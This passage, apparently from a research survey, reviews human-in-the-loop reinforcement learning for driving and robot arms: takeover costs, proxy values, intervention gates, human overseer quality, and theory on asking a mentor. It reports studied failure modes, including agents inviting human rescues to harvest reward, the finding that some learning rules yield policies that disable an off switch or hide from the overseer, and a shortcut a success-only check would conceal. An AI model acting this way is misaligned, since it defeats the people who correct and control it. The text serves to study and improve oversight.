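HACO applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover and sets it to zero for the rest. Li, Peng and Zhou reason that the human objected to the action that triggered the takeover. A person who takes the wheel usually keeps it until the danger is over, whatever the agent proposes in the meantime. If every step carried a cost, the penalty would grow with the length of the takeover, which the agent's later proposals don't affect. EGPO applies the cost at every step, which makes sense because a program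 takes over instead of a human, and the gate checks each new proposal separately.

Even a charge at the first step can fall on the wrong action, because people react late. By the time the human presses the paddle, the agent may already be braking. Li, Peng and Zhou tried a constant cost of 1 per takeover, which punishes such an agent for doing the right thing. The resulting agent stayed at its starting point throughout the tests. The cost based on similarity mostly avoids this, since an agent that is already doing what the human does pays little or nothing. (Late reactions are also dangerous in themselves. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), another driving study, a delay of 0.3 seconds in the expert's takeover raised the rate of collisions with the road user who had triggered it from 11.1% to 28.0%.)

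Removing the takeover cost brought back the exploit from EGPO. The agent drove directly at the road boundary and did not complete any test episodes. Li, Peng and Zhou explain that the proxy value function estimates the value of the mixed behaviour policy, which includes the human's actions, so the estimate can be high where the agent alone would fail.

### Why some learning rules ignore the overseer

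The exploit is not inevitable in theory. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the Markov decision process with a rule that can change an action before it reaches the environment, and work out which policy each common learning method would converge to.

Some methods score a policy only by the total reward it collects. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and keep what scores well. The overseer's actions affect that total, so the best policy under these methods takes them into account. It may disable an off switch or stay out of the overseer's sight to avoid overrides that reduce reward, and it will invite overrides that increase reward.

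Q-learning behaves differently if the system records the action that was carried out. Its update combines the result of that action with the highest value available in the next state, as if no overseer will step in there. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning then settles on the policy that would be best without any overseer. They show the same for methods that estimate the next state's value by sampling an action from the agent's own policy. If the update instead uses the next action carried out, which may be the overseer's, the estimates include the overseer's help.

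HACO's update takes the next action from the agent's own policy, but this does not guarantee that the agent will ignore the human. The proof describes the long run, when the agent has learned the true consequences of its actions. But a human who prevents every attempt to leave the road keeps the outcome out of the data, so nothing corrects the network's estimate of the value of driving off the road if it is too high. This is probably why HACO needs an explicit cost for takeovers.

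### Proxy values with a fixed scale

HACO's preference term pushes the values of the two actions apart without saying what either should be. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, fix the scale. Their method, PVP, trains the network towards a value of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action it replaced:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\lvert Q(s,a_h)-1\rvert^2 + \lvert Q(s,a_n)+1\rvert^2\,\bigr]$$

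As in HACO, an update without rewards spreads these values to the steps the agent drove by itself. PVP has no separate takeover cost because a proposal that prompts a takeover already has a value near −1.

It would be simpler to give the agent a reward of +1 whenever the human drives and −1 for each action that the human overrides. But the −1 can't be used in Q-learning, because Q-learning requires the state that each action led to and the car never carried out the overridden action. With only the +1, the agent in a preliminary experiment learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. It always behaved badly, which kept the human driving and earned the reward at every step.

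### Thirty violations in 30,000 steps

Li, Peng and Zhou trained HACO three times, with one person supervising each run. A run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove 8,316 of those steps on average, just under 28%. That comes to about 14 minutes of driving, although the person had to pay attention for the full 50. The human's share of the driving fell as training went on.

HACO had an average of 30 collisions per training run, with a standard deviation of 11. SAC with a collision penalty had about 2,770 in a million training steps, and other standard methods had between 1,840 and 24,340 during training. The finished HACO and SAC agents were about equally good. HACO's completed 83% of test episodes with 0.79 collisions per episode, and SAC's completed 82% with 0.73.

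HACO had about 0.0010 collisions per step and SAC about 0.0028, so training with a human was not quite three times as safe per step. HACO's collision total was about 90 times lower because it also ran for only 30,000 steps, while SAC ran for a million, about 33 times as many.

Two other comparisons in the same simulator can be split up in the same way. Peng and colleagues tested EGPO on a single map with a human in place of the network. Their ordinary learner was SAC with a Lagrangian penalty. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested H-DSAC, a version of PVP whose network estimates the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average.

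| Method | Collisions with a human | Collisions of an ordinary learner | Fewer steps by a factor of | Fewer collisions per step by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, one map | 6 in 15,000 steps | 453 in 185,000 steps | 12 | 6 |
| HACO | 30 in 30,000 steps | 2,768 in 1,000,000 steps | 33 | 2.8 |
| H-DSAC | 32 in 50,000 steps | 7,940 in 1,000,000 steps | 20 | 12 |

In all three, shorter training accounts for more of the saving than safer steps do. Training is shorter partly because the human's takeovers supply demonstrations exactly where the agent goes wrong, and it learns faster from them. But the million steps were a fixed budget, and an ordinary learner might have reached the same standard earlier. The EGPO trial is the fairest comparison in this respect because it stopped the ordinary learner when its results were similar, at 94% success against 90%.

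The factors are rough. Two teams trained SAC in this simulator for a million steps, and one counted nearly three times as many collisions as the other. The average over a whole run also doesn't show how dangerous the early steps were. The evidence from human participants comes from very few runs, with three each for HACO and H-DSAC and a small trial with one staff member for EGPO. Someone with slower reactions or less patience could have produced very different results.

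The human overseers were not perfect drivers. For H-DSAC, Li, Wang and colleagues recorded a person driving alone for 50,000 steps, who had 23 collisions. When a person shared control with an untrained agent for the same number of steps, there were only about nine more. Better learning algorithms could therefore have removed only a small part of the remaining collisions, and getting the total far below about 20 would have required the overseer to drive better.

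Protecting the agent during training also does not guarantee that it learns the task. Li, Peng and Zhou tested HG-DAgger, an earlier method in which a human takes over and the agent simply imitates the recorded driving. The agent had 38 collisions during training, nearly as few as with HACO, but afterwards it completed only 4% of test episodes. IWR, another imitation method that gives extra weight to the takeover data, reached 64%, with 77 collisions during training. Both methods used 50,000 steps of data. Of these, 30,000 were human driving recorded beforehand, because smaller recordings did not teach the agents to drive at all.

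HACO also worked in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, where the agent learned from images. After 8,000 steps and ten minutes of training, it completed 35% of test episodes in an unfamiliar town. PPO needed 500,000 steps to do equally well, and it had about seven times as many violations in the tests. Li, Peng and Zhou do not give a count of violations during CARLA training. They also mention that the agents learned to drive slowly and to give way too often at junctions, because the human drivers usually got the car out of trouble by slowing down.

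### HIL-SERL: takeovers on real robot arms

Studies on physical machines rarely count violations. The robot-arm studies described below report how often the trained robot succeeds, how long training takes and, in most cases, how much the human had to help.

The best-known method of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It adds human takeovers to SERL. An operator watches the robot arm and can steer it at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and turns in all directions. An image classifier gives a reward only when it detects that the task is finished.

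The system has two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other holds everything that happens during training. Each takeover goes into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Since half of every training batch comes from the demonstration store, the network trains on each correction much more often than on an ordinary step. The operator helps a lot at first, then gives shorter corrections and eventually none.

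The tasks included inserting memory modules and a solid-state drive into a motherboard, assembling a shelf, and using two arms to fit part of a car dashboard. Nearly all took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt task took six. Each finished policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Policies trained to imitate the human, mostly with the same number of corrections, succeeded in an average of 49.7% of attempts and took almost twice as long per attempt.

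To isolate the effect of the takeovers, Luo, Xu and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations. The success rate fell to 48% on the memory module task and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, because that movement is too quick for a person to correct. The hardest physical task in the study, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, also used demonstrations and no takeovers.

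HIL-SERL does not penalize the robot for takeovers, yet the operators' share of the steps fell to zero in the tasks shown. The exploit from the driving studies did not appear, possibly because of how the operators intervened. Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend making specific corrections and then returning control to the robot. They warn against long takeovers in which the operator repeatedly completes the task, because doing this early in training makes the value estimates too high.

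The HIL-SERL paper reports that the robot learned without damaging the delicate computer parts, and that the computer started up after the robot had assembled it. It does not count collisions, drops or excessive forces during training. Shithil and Liu found that such counts were high when a robot learned a similar USB task with SERL. A low-level controller that limits how hard the arm can press also provided some of the protection in HIL-SERL.

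### RLIF: the takeover as the only penalty

HIL-SERL rewards success and treats takeovers as extra data. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from the same laboratory, uses takeovers as its only reward signal, with no task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Q-learning then spreads the penalty to earlier steps, so the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers.

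RLIF is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that imitates the driver would learn to do the same, but it would be better to avoid getting so close. RLIF can learn this because it doesn't treat the driver's braking as the correct action.

Luo, Dong and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with programs as overseers, some of them deliberately made bad at the task. In the main tests, an overseer of any skill took over with 95% probability whenever a separate value function scored the overseer's action clearly above the agent's. On a two-legged walking task, RLIF trained an agent to 103% of the reference score with an overseer that reached only about 20% itself. HG-DAgger, which copies the overseer, reached 12%. When the same weak overseer took over at random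 moments, RLIF reached only 19%, so the method depends on people taking over at the right times.

An agent trained only to avoid takeovers might also do nothing, like the HACO agent that stayed at its starting point. RLIF therefore works only if the overseer steps in when the agent wastes time as well as when it is in danger. This was apparently not a problem for a real robot arm with a human overseer. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in 20 minutes, including pauses, and then succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Luo, Dong and colleagues report no violations for either task and leave the safety of such training to future work.

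### When a rescued attempt counts as a success

When a human intervenes, a reward for finishing the task, as in HIL-SERL, can reinforce the mistake that led to the intervention. Suppose a robot grasps a plug badly, the operator takes over and fixes the grasp, and the attempt succeeds 40 steps later. Q-learning passes the reward of 1 back through the whole attempt. With $\gamma=0.99$, the step before the takeover gets a value of about 0.67, although it was part of the mistake. The robot may then repeat the bad grasp. This is a milder version of the driving exploit, in which the agent is rewarded for the human's correction.

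Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct the credit with a method called PACT. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates from the camera images how much of the task is done. If its estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT treats the steps from that point on as faulty. It then compares the values of the two actions at the moment of the takeover:

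$$A = \max\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{agent}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\bigr)$$

If the network rates the agent's action above the human's, its estimates contradict the human's decision, and $A$ measures by how much. PACT subtracts $A$ from the training targets of the faulty steps, with more weight on those nearest the end of the faulty stretch. If the network already rates the human's action higher, $A$ is zero and the targets don't change. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the human's action and away from its own.

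On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT succeeded in 82.5% of test attempts on average, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. Humans controlled 32.3% of the training steps instead of 47.1%, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81. In the hardest task, an assembly, PACT succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 10%. HIL-SERL's scores are much lower here than in its own paper, but the robot and the tasks were different and most training runs were shorter. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured success, time and human help, but not violations.

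*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for success with a penalty for takeovers. The robot starts with a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. This policy stays frozen while a second network learns small corrections to add to the policy's actions. The corrections start at zero, so the robot at first moves exactly as the imitation policy would.

The takeover penalty covers the three steps before a takeover, since the mistake may have begun slightly earlier. The penalty is 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so that the penalties for a robot that makes many mistakes don't outweigh the reward of 10 for success. In a simple peg task, training with the penalties was complete after 8 minutes, while training without them was still incomplete after 30 and the operator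 had to keep helping throughout. Imitating the human's corrections mattered even more, and success without it was only 20%.

On the other tasks, Res-HIL's final success rates were between 88% and 100%. HIL-SERL matched it on the peg tasks but never learned to route a cable around a post and plug it in. In the remaining task, fitting a lid into an opening, the robot was supposed to insert one edge first. HIL-SERL sometimes took a shortcut by pushing the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, which gave HIL-SERL a success rate of 84%. If they had checked only whether the lid ended up inside, the rate would have been 100% and concealed the problem. They did not count these shortcuts during training.

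### A real car on a university campus

After the simulator tests, Li, Wang and colleagues trained H-DSAC on a real vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. The policy started with random weights. A driver supervised it and could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, a little under three hours.

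For the first 10,000 steps, the car's behaviour was highly random and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, although its speed still varied noticeably. Takeovers increased again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more difficult traffic, and then declined. From about 80,000 steps the car could complete the route by itself. In the tests it avoided a pedestrian while turning left and stopped for another who was crossing. It also handled a second route it had not trained on, including an intersection with heavy traffic.

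Li, Wang and colleagues report the takeover rate on the campus but not the number of collisions or near misses. At the collision rate they measured in the simulator, 100,000 steps would have meant about 64 collisions. The real number was presumably far lower, since the simulated roads are deliberately filled with obstacles and a driver in a real car has much more reason to be careful. A falling takeover rate doesn't prove that the car is driving more safely, because the rate also falls when the driver comes to trust the car more.

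## When to intervene, and how well people do it

In most of the takeover studies, a person decided when to take the controls. A program can also decide, and either call a person when a score crosses a threshold or correct the agent itself. The rule for when to intervene, called the gate, determines which dangers get noticed and how closely a person has to watch.

### A person watches and decides

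HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, adds takeovers to DAgger. The expert watches the learner, takes control when it gets into trouble and hands control back afterwards. In HACO and HIL-SERL, a human also decides when to take over.

A person can recognise a danger that nobody thought to program, but has to watch all the time and guess what the agent will do next. The guessing is necessary because people take time to react. If a car travels at speed $v$, the overseer needs $t$ seconds to react and the brakes slow the car at rate $a$, the car stops after

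$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². A one-second delay adds 28 metres, so the overseer has to decide to brake 83 metres before a wall. If the overseer decides at 55 metres, the car hits the wall at about 71 km/h.

Suppose the agent has learned to brake 70 metres from the wall, which is safe. At 83 metres, the overseer can't tell it from an agent that will never brake, and must either take over from a competent driver or wait and risk a crash. At 10 km/h, the agent travels less than three metres during the same delay, so the overseer has room to wait.

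Delay also makes it harder to tell from the training data which action was the mistake. If a person takes a second to react, an agent that acts ten times a second will take ten more actions before the takeover. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by lowering the estimated value of up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover, which is one second at the robot's control rate.

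### Showing the overseer where the agent is heading

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a program that helps people predict where a simulated car is heading. Once a second, the program computes the car's path over the next ten steps, assuming the car repeats its current action, and draws it on the screen with red dots if it leads to a collision and green dots if it is safe.

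The forecast also supplies training data. When the person takes over, the method assumes that they would prefer their own action $a_h$ to the agent's action $a_n$ in the next few forecast states as well. For each forecast state $\tilde s$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(a_h|\tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n|\tilde s)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more probable than the agent's. In this way the agent learns about dangerous states that the takeover kept it from reaching. If the method copies the preference too far ahead, the human's action no longer fits. Steering left to avoid a cone is wrong once the car has passed it. Four steps worked best in the driving task.

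In Cai and colleagues' tests of their method with human overseers and 10,000 training steps, people drove 29% of the time and the finished agent completed 76% of test episodes. With PVP, which uses proxy values of +1 and −1, people drove 49% of the time and the agent completed 46% of test episodes. Cai and colleagues also tracked their own method's safety cost during training, but they compared it with other methods only on human effort and test performance, not on training collisions. None of their ablations removes the display alone, so the gain may come mostly from the extra training data.

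A one-second forecast is too short for fast driving. The braking distance $v^2/2a$ exceeds the distance covered in one second at speeds above $2a$, which is 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) with the brakes assumed here. Above that speed, a collision appears on the screen only when braking can no longer prevent it. A longer forecast would be less accurate, particularly in traffic. The simple predictor that Cai and colleagues propose for real cars treats all other road users as stationary.

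### A score that calls for help

SafeDAgger, which Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed in 2016, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert acts. ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, calls the person when novelty or risk is too high. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the policy disagree, and risk by the estimated chance that the robot will fail the task. The designers choose how much human help to allow, and the method sets its thresholds to match. RAIL, a driving framework from January 2026, also uses risk to decide when to intervene.

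With such a gate, the person can do something else until the alarm sounds. But a novelty score misses dangers in situations that look familiar, and a risk score misses dangers absent from its training data. Because the person has not been watching, they also need time to work out what is happening. A robot arm can usually stop and wait during that time, but a car travelling at 100 km/h cannot.

Cai and colleagues tested several gates with human overseers in the same simulator:

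| Method | What starts a takeover | Steps under human control | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | a person | 29% | 76% |
| ThriftyDAgger | novelty or risk score | 32% | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | uncertainty score | 38% | 36% |
| PVP | a person | 49% | 46% |
| IWR | a person | 52% | 23% |

ThriftyDAgger did about as well as PVP with a third less human driving. This does not show that its way of deciding when the human takes over is better, because the two methods also learn from takeovers differently, and ThriftyDAgger's share of human control depends partly on the budget its designers set.

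### A program that corrects the agent

Three systems from 2026 give most of the overseer's work to a program and keep a person as backup. Liu and colleagues designed AutoSERL, the system that keeps a robot near one demonstrated path, after looking at why people stepped in during HIL-SERL training. People intervened when the robot hovered around one spot, moved steadily away from the target because its value estimates were wrong, or hit obstacles. AutoSERL detects all three problems from the position of the robot's hand. For example, it treats the robot as stuck if the point on the path nearest the hand has moved less than 5 mm in 20 steps while the hand is near the object.

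Using these rules instead of human interventions, AutoSERL reached a perfect test score at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. It learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. A person still marked each success by hand. With the path guidance but no recovery routine, the robot did worse than with no guidance at all, because the path sometimes led it into positions where it got stuck.

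AutoSERL's rules also depend only on position. In a ring-moving task, the gripper closed without grasping the ring, but AutoSERL still steered it back to the path and on towards the destination.

*UniIntervene* watches for lack of progress instead. A network estimates a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1 for how far the task has advanced, and the gate adds up how far recent gains fall short of an expected gain $\epsilon$:

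$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\epsilon - (V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\bigr]$$

The factor $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. If the expected gain is 0.01 per step and the value stays at 0.4 for ten steps, the shortfalls add up to 0.1 before weighting and give a score of 0.06 after it. A brief dip barely raises the score, which is useful because robots often lose a little progress while regrasping something. When the score is too high, the system looks up a similar difficulty in its records, finds a good state that the robot later reached, and steers towards it.

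On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of the steps, compared with 34.3% for plain HIL-SERL, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But the gate can miss harm that does not slow the robot down, because the training labels for $V_t$ rise evenly from 0 to 1 in every successful episode and stay at 0 in failed ones. If the robot scrapes a circuit board but still inserts the module, the labels still rise to 1.

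Both systems use rules or networks fixed before training, although the agent needs different help as it improves. In *UniIntervene++*, a scheduler learns during training whether to hand the next step to the agent, a controller that returns the hand to a demonstrated path, or a task plan built from ready-made movements. Each call for help carries a small penalty. The system also regularly makes the agent work alone for a while, because successes with help are weak evidence of what it can do unaided. After several good results, the system lengthens these test periods.

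| Method | Steps under human control | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

Across five real-robot tasks, some form of help controlled an average of 56% of the steps over the whole of training with UniIntervene++, but nearly all of this help came from programs instead of people. The agent became more independent as it learned. In the ring-moving task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. The task plan was the most important form of help. When the researchers removed it in two tasks, the agent scored zero on both.

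Someone has to keep watching the agent even if humans rarely take control. In the longest run, which lasted 131 minutes, a human controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Human takeovers happened mostly early in training, when the agent could get into unsafe states, so these few seconds matter most for safety.

The HIL-SERL results also show how much human intervention varies. In both studies, the same laboratory tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard, with the same type of robot arm. People controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. The task settings and the operators' patience may both have differed.

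### What makes people step in

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. They also trained a separate agent to do each task well and used its value estimates to score everyone's actions.

For all eight participants, takeovers differed from other moments in that the estimated value had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as at other times, so people do not seem to have been reacting to single bad actions.

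Corrections were often poor by the same measure. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and the low end of that range is close to chance. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how long the task would take after each action, as a multiple of the time it would take after the best action. The multiple averaged 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeover segments, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took over.

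The score measures speed, so the corrections may have been better than they look. A person who backs the arm away from an obstacle before trying again loses progress and gets a negative score, although this may be what a careful operator should do. The reference agent can also undervalue strategies it never learned. Some people grasped an object from the left where the trained policy tended to grasp it from the right, and both worked. Still, demonstrations by people scored much better on the same measure, so taking over mid-attempt does seem harder than starting fresh.

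### Stalled progress is not danger

The participants had agreed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and nothing in the simulator could break. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people react to danger, but it suggests what human overseers catch when nobody tells them to look specifically for danger.

An overseer who intervenes only when progress stalls will miss dangers such as a car accelerating towards a wall, which makes progress until it crashes. A program trained to imitate that overseer will miss them too. But a robot that hovers over a socket for a minute may prompt several takeovers without endangering anything. According to *UniIntervene*, such harmless but fruitless attempts are the main reason people have to help during real-robot training. A falling intervention rate may therefore mean only that the robot gets stuck less often.

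The overseer's instructions probably matter. Cai and colleagues told participants to put safe completion first and to step in only when the forecast path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted.

### Why simulated overseers can mislead

Testing with people is slow, so researchers often use a program as the overseer. In RLIF's main simulations, the program usually took over when its own action had a clearly higher value than the agent's. The program was therefore reacting to single bad actions, which Teegavarapu and colleagues did not find people doing.

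They instead built a simulated overseer that compares the reference agent's current value estimate with the estimate from $k$ steps ago, and is more likely to take over if the change is below a threshold $\delta$. The best fit to the human data was $k=9$ and $\delta=-0.158$. The fitted overseer therefore becomes more likely to act after a clear setback, but not after a pause in progress.

To see whether this matters, researchers had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, then repeated the experiment with three kinds of simulated overseer. The six methods ranked in the same order with the overseer based on progress as they did with people. An overseer that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and one that stepped in at random made HIL-SERL look better than it did with people. A method can therefore rank first in simulation because its assumptions match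 those built into the simulated overseer.

The new overseer is still a crude model of a person. On held-out human data, it predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted interventions were right, compared with 8.4% for guessing at the same overall rate. The ranking also concerned final success. A safety study would need a simulated overseer that predicts how many violations happen under a human one, and nobody has checked whether any does.

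### Handovers on complex robots

Using a knob to take over a robot arm is fairly easy, but taking over a humanoid robot is harder because the operator has to match the position of its entire body. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes a handover that takes two people. A supervisor watches for trouble and pauses the robot. An operator in a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before the supervisor switches control. A filter smooths out any sudden jump in the joints.

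Even skilled operators started badly. They could not feel what the robot was touching, and they hesitated, pulled the hand back, or carried on from a position that was about to fail. ROVE calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the useful part of the correction. It applies a large penalty at the end of this stage, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure in the value estimates, and the recovery that follows gets credit for finishing the task.

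The robot learned to put bread in a toaster and to erase a whiteboard. Over three rounds of practice and correction, its success rate rose from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster and from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard. HG-DAgger, which copied everything the operators did, ended up with a lower success rate than the policy trained on demonstrations alone in both tasks, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had.

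In a separate comparison on the whiteboard, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%. This is a difference of three attempts in 20, so it is weaker evidence than the failure of HG-DAgger. None of these results applies to emergencies, because the handover requires the robot to stand still while the operator gets ready, and a robot that is falling over cannot do that.

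### Weighting corrections by how reliable they are

An agent could learn more from good corrections than from bad ones if it could tell them apart. SiLRI (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how uncertain the human's behaviour is in each state. It requires the agent to stay close to what people did in states where they act consistently, and gives it more freedom to follow its own value estimates where their actions vary.

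Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, refine this by judging each part of an action separately. Someone plugging in a charger may move one joint of the robot's arm almost identically every time and another quite differently. A network predicts the average correction $\hat a_i$ for each part $i$ of the action, and its spread $\sigma_i$. The agent then maximises its estimated return while keeping

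$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

below a limit, where $D$ is the number of parts. In the charging task, the spread of human corrections differed by a factor of about three between the steadiest and the most variable joint. Because the formula squares the spread, the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the steadiest joint.

BEE keeps a pretrained vision-language-action policy frozen and learns only adjustments to its movements. On three real tasks and one simulated task, it averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for RLT, a method that adjusts the same kind of policy but stores human corrections without weighting them. People controlled 30.5% of the training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. Weighting by joint made no difference to success on the charging task, which was nearly perfect with or without it, but helped greatly with hanging up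 a bag of snacks.

Consistency is only a proxy for quality, so if an operator makes the same mistake every time, BEE will hold the agent most tightly to that mistake. Zhao and colleagues mention using several operators as a next step, which would help if the operators have different bad habits. They also warn that the estimated spread is less reliable where people rarely intervened, and those places may include the rarest dangers.

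### Copy the correction, take it as a hint, or only note the mistake?

Researchers disagree about what an agent should learn when a human takes over. HG-DAgger treats the human's actions as correct. RLIF uses only the fact that the human intervened, while *Q-OIL* and *ReF-HIL* use the human's actions to guide the agent's search for better ones.

Copying works well when the overseer is good. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations, HG-DAgger was competitive when the overseer always succeeded but fell behind as the overseer got worse. Copying can also supply information that other signals lack. With a program as the overseer, Cai and colleagues reached 81% success by combining copying with forecast preferences, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for the preferences alone. But in the humanoid results, copying clumsy takeovers made the robot worse.

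RLIF far outperformed HG-DAgger with a weak simulated overseer, but in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study with real people, HG-DAgger learned something while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. The timing of takeovers probably explains much of this reversal. RLIF penalises the step just before a takeover, which is the right step if the overseer reacts to a bad action at once. But if people react to a stall that began nine steps earlier, RLIF still penalises whatever the robot did last.

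Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method gives the agent a small bonus $b$ for actions like those the human took. The danger is that Q-learning would pass the bonus back to the mistake that caused the takeover, and the agent would learn to invite more of them. They prevent this with two value networks. One learns from the task reward alone, and the other adds the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the first:

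$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human in control}] + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The bonus therefore stays on the human's own steps. As the human takes over less often, fewer steps carry a bonus, and the task reward becomes the main training signal. Success stayed stable across a 50-fold range of bonus sizes. With a single network, large bonuses ruined training.

The method also copies the human's actions, but with a low weight. Without the bonus, it is a combination of copying and ordinary reinforcement learning, so comparing the two versions isolates the bonus's effect. On a real two-armed robot, adding the bonus raised success from 0% to 50% at putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, and from 30% to 70% at pouring coffee beans from a test tube. People also controlled a smaller share of the training steps, 18.1% instead of 25.2% for the backpack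 and 10.7% instead of 23.8% for the coffee beans. The coffee test had only ten attempts per method.

ReF-HIL draws a boundary around the actions that people have taken in similar states. The agent can choose whichever action inside the boundary it estimates to be best, without a penalty for departing from the human's exact movement. The estimated value of an action outside the boundary falls with its distance from a reference action learned from successful human examples. On five real tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, and its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. ReF-HIL performed better overall than HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI.

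The evidence from real people thus favours using corrections as hints, with light copying, unless the overseer is very skilled. But these comparisons measure success and human effort rather than violations, and the agent cannot tell from a takeover alone whether it was in danger or merely stuck. ReF-HIL comes closest to making that distinction, because the overseer can mark a state as beyond recovery. The system then values that state as if the task will never be finished, with a small penalty for every remaining step. A robot that has snapped a connector therefore gets the same score as one that hovers above the socket until time runs out.

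## What can be proved about asking a human for help

Experiments with human overseers measure violations in particular environments, usually over a few runs, while a proof can cover every environment that meets its assumptions. Several researchers have therefore studied idealised agents that can ask a human, called a mentor or advisor, what to do. They have proved limits on how much harm such an agent does and how often it has to ask.

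### Why ordinary guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

Learning theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. They typically prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An algorithm with a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps loses 1,000 units of reward over a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step.

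No algorithm can promise this in every world that contains traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in the first state and earns a reward of 1 on every step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to the second state and earns nothing from then on. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out without risking the trap. If it chooses at random, it loses half of the possible reward on average, however long it runs.

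Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that the world has no traps, or that the agent starts afresh in each episode. Others judge the agent only on how well it acts from its current situation, so an agent in the trap is doing perfectly, because nothing it could do would earn more. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of worlds explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. Such algorithms are no use for controlling a spacecraft or assisting in surgery, unless a simulator can reproduce all the relevant details.

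### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set reward aside and study only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run, and the regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

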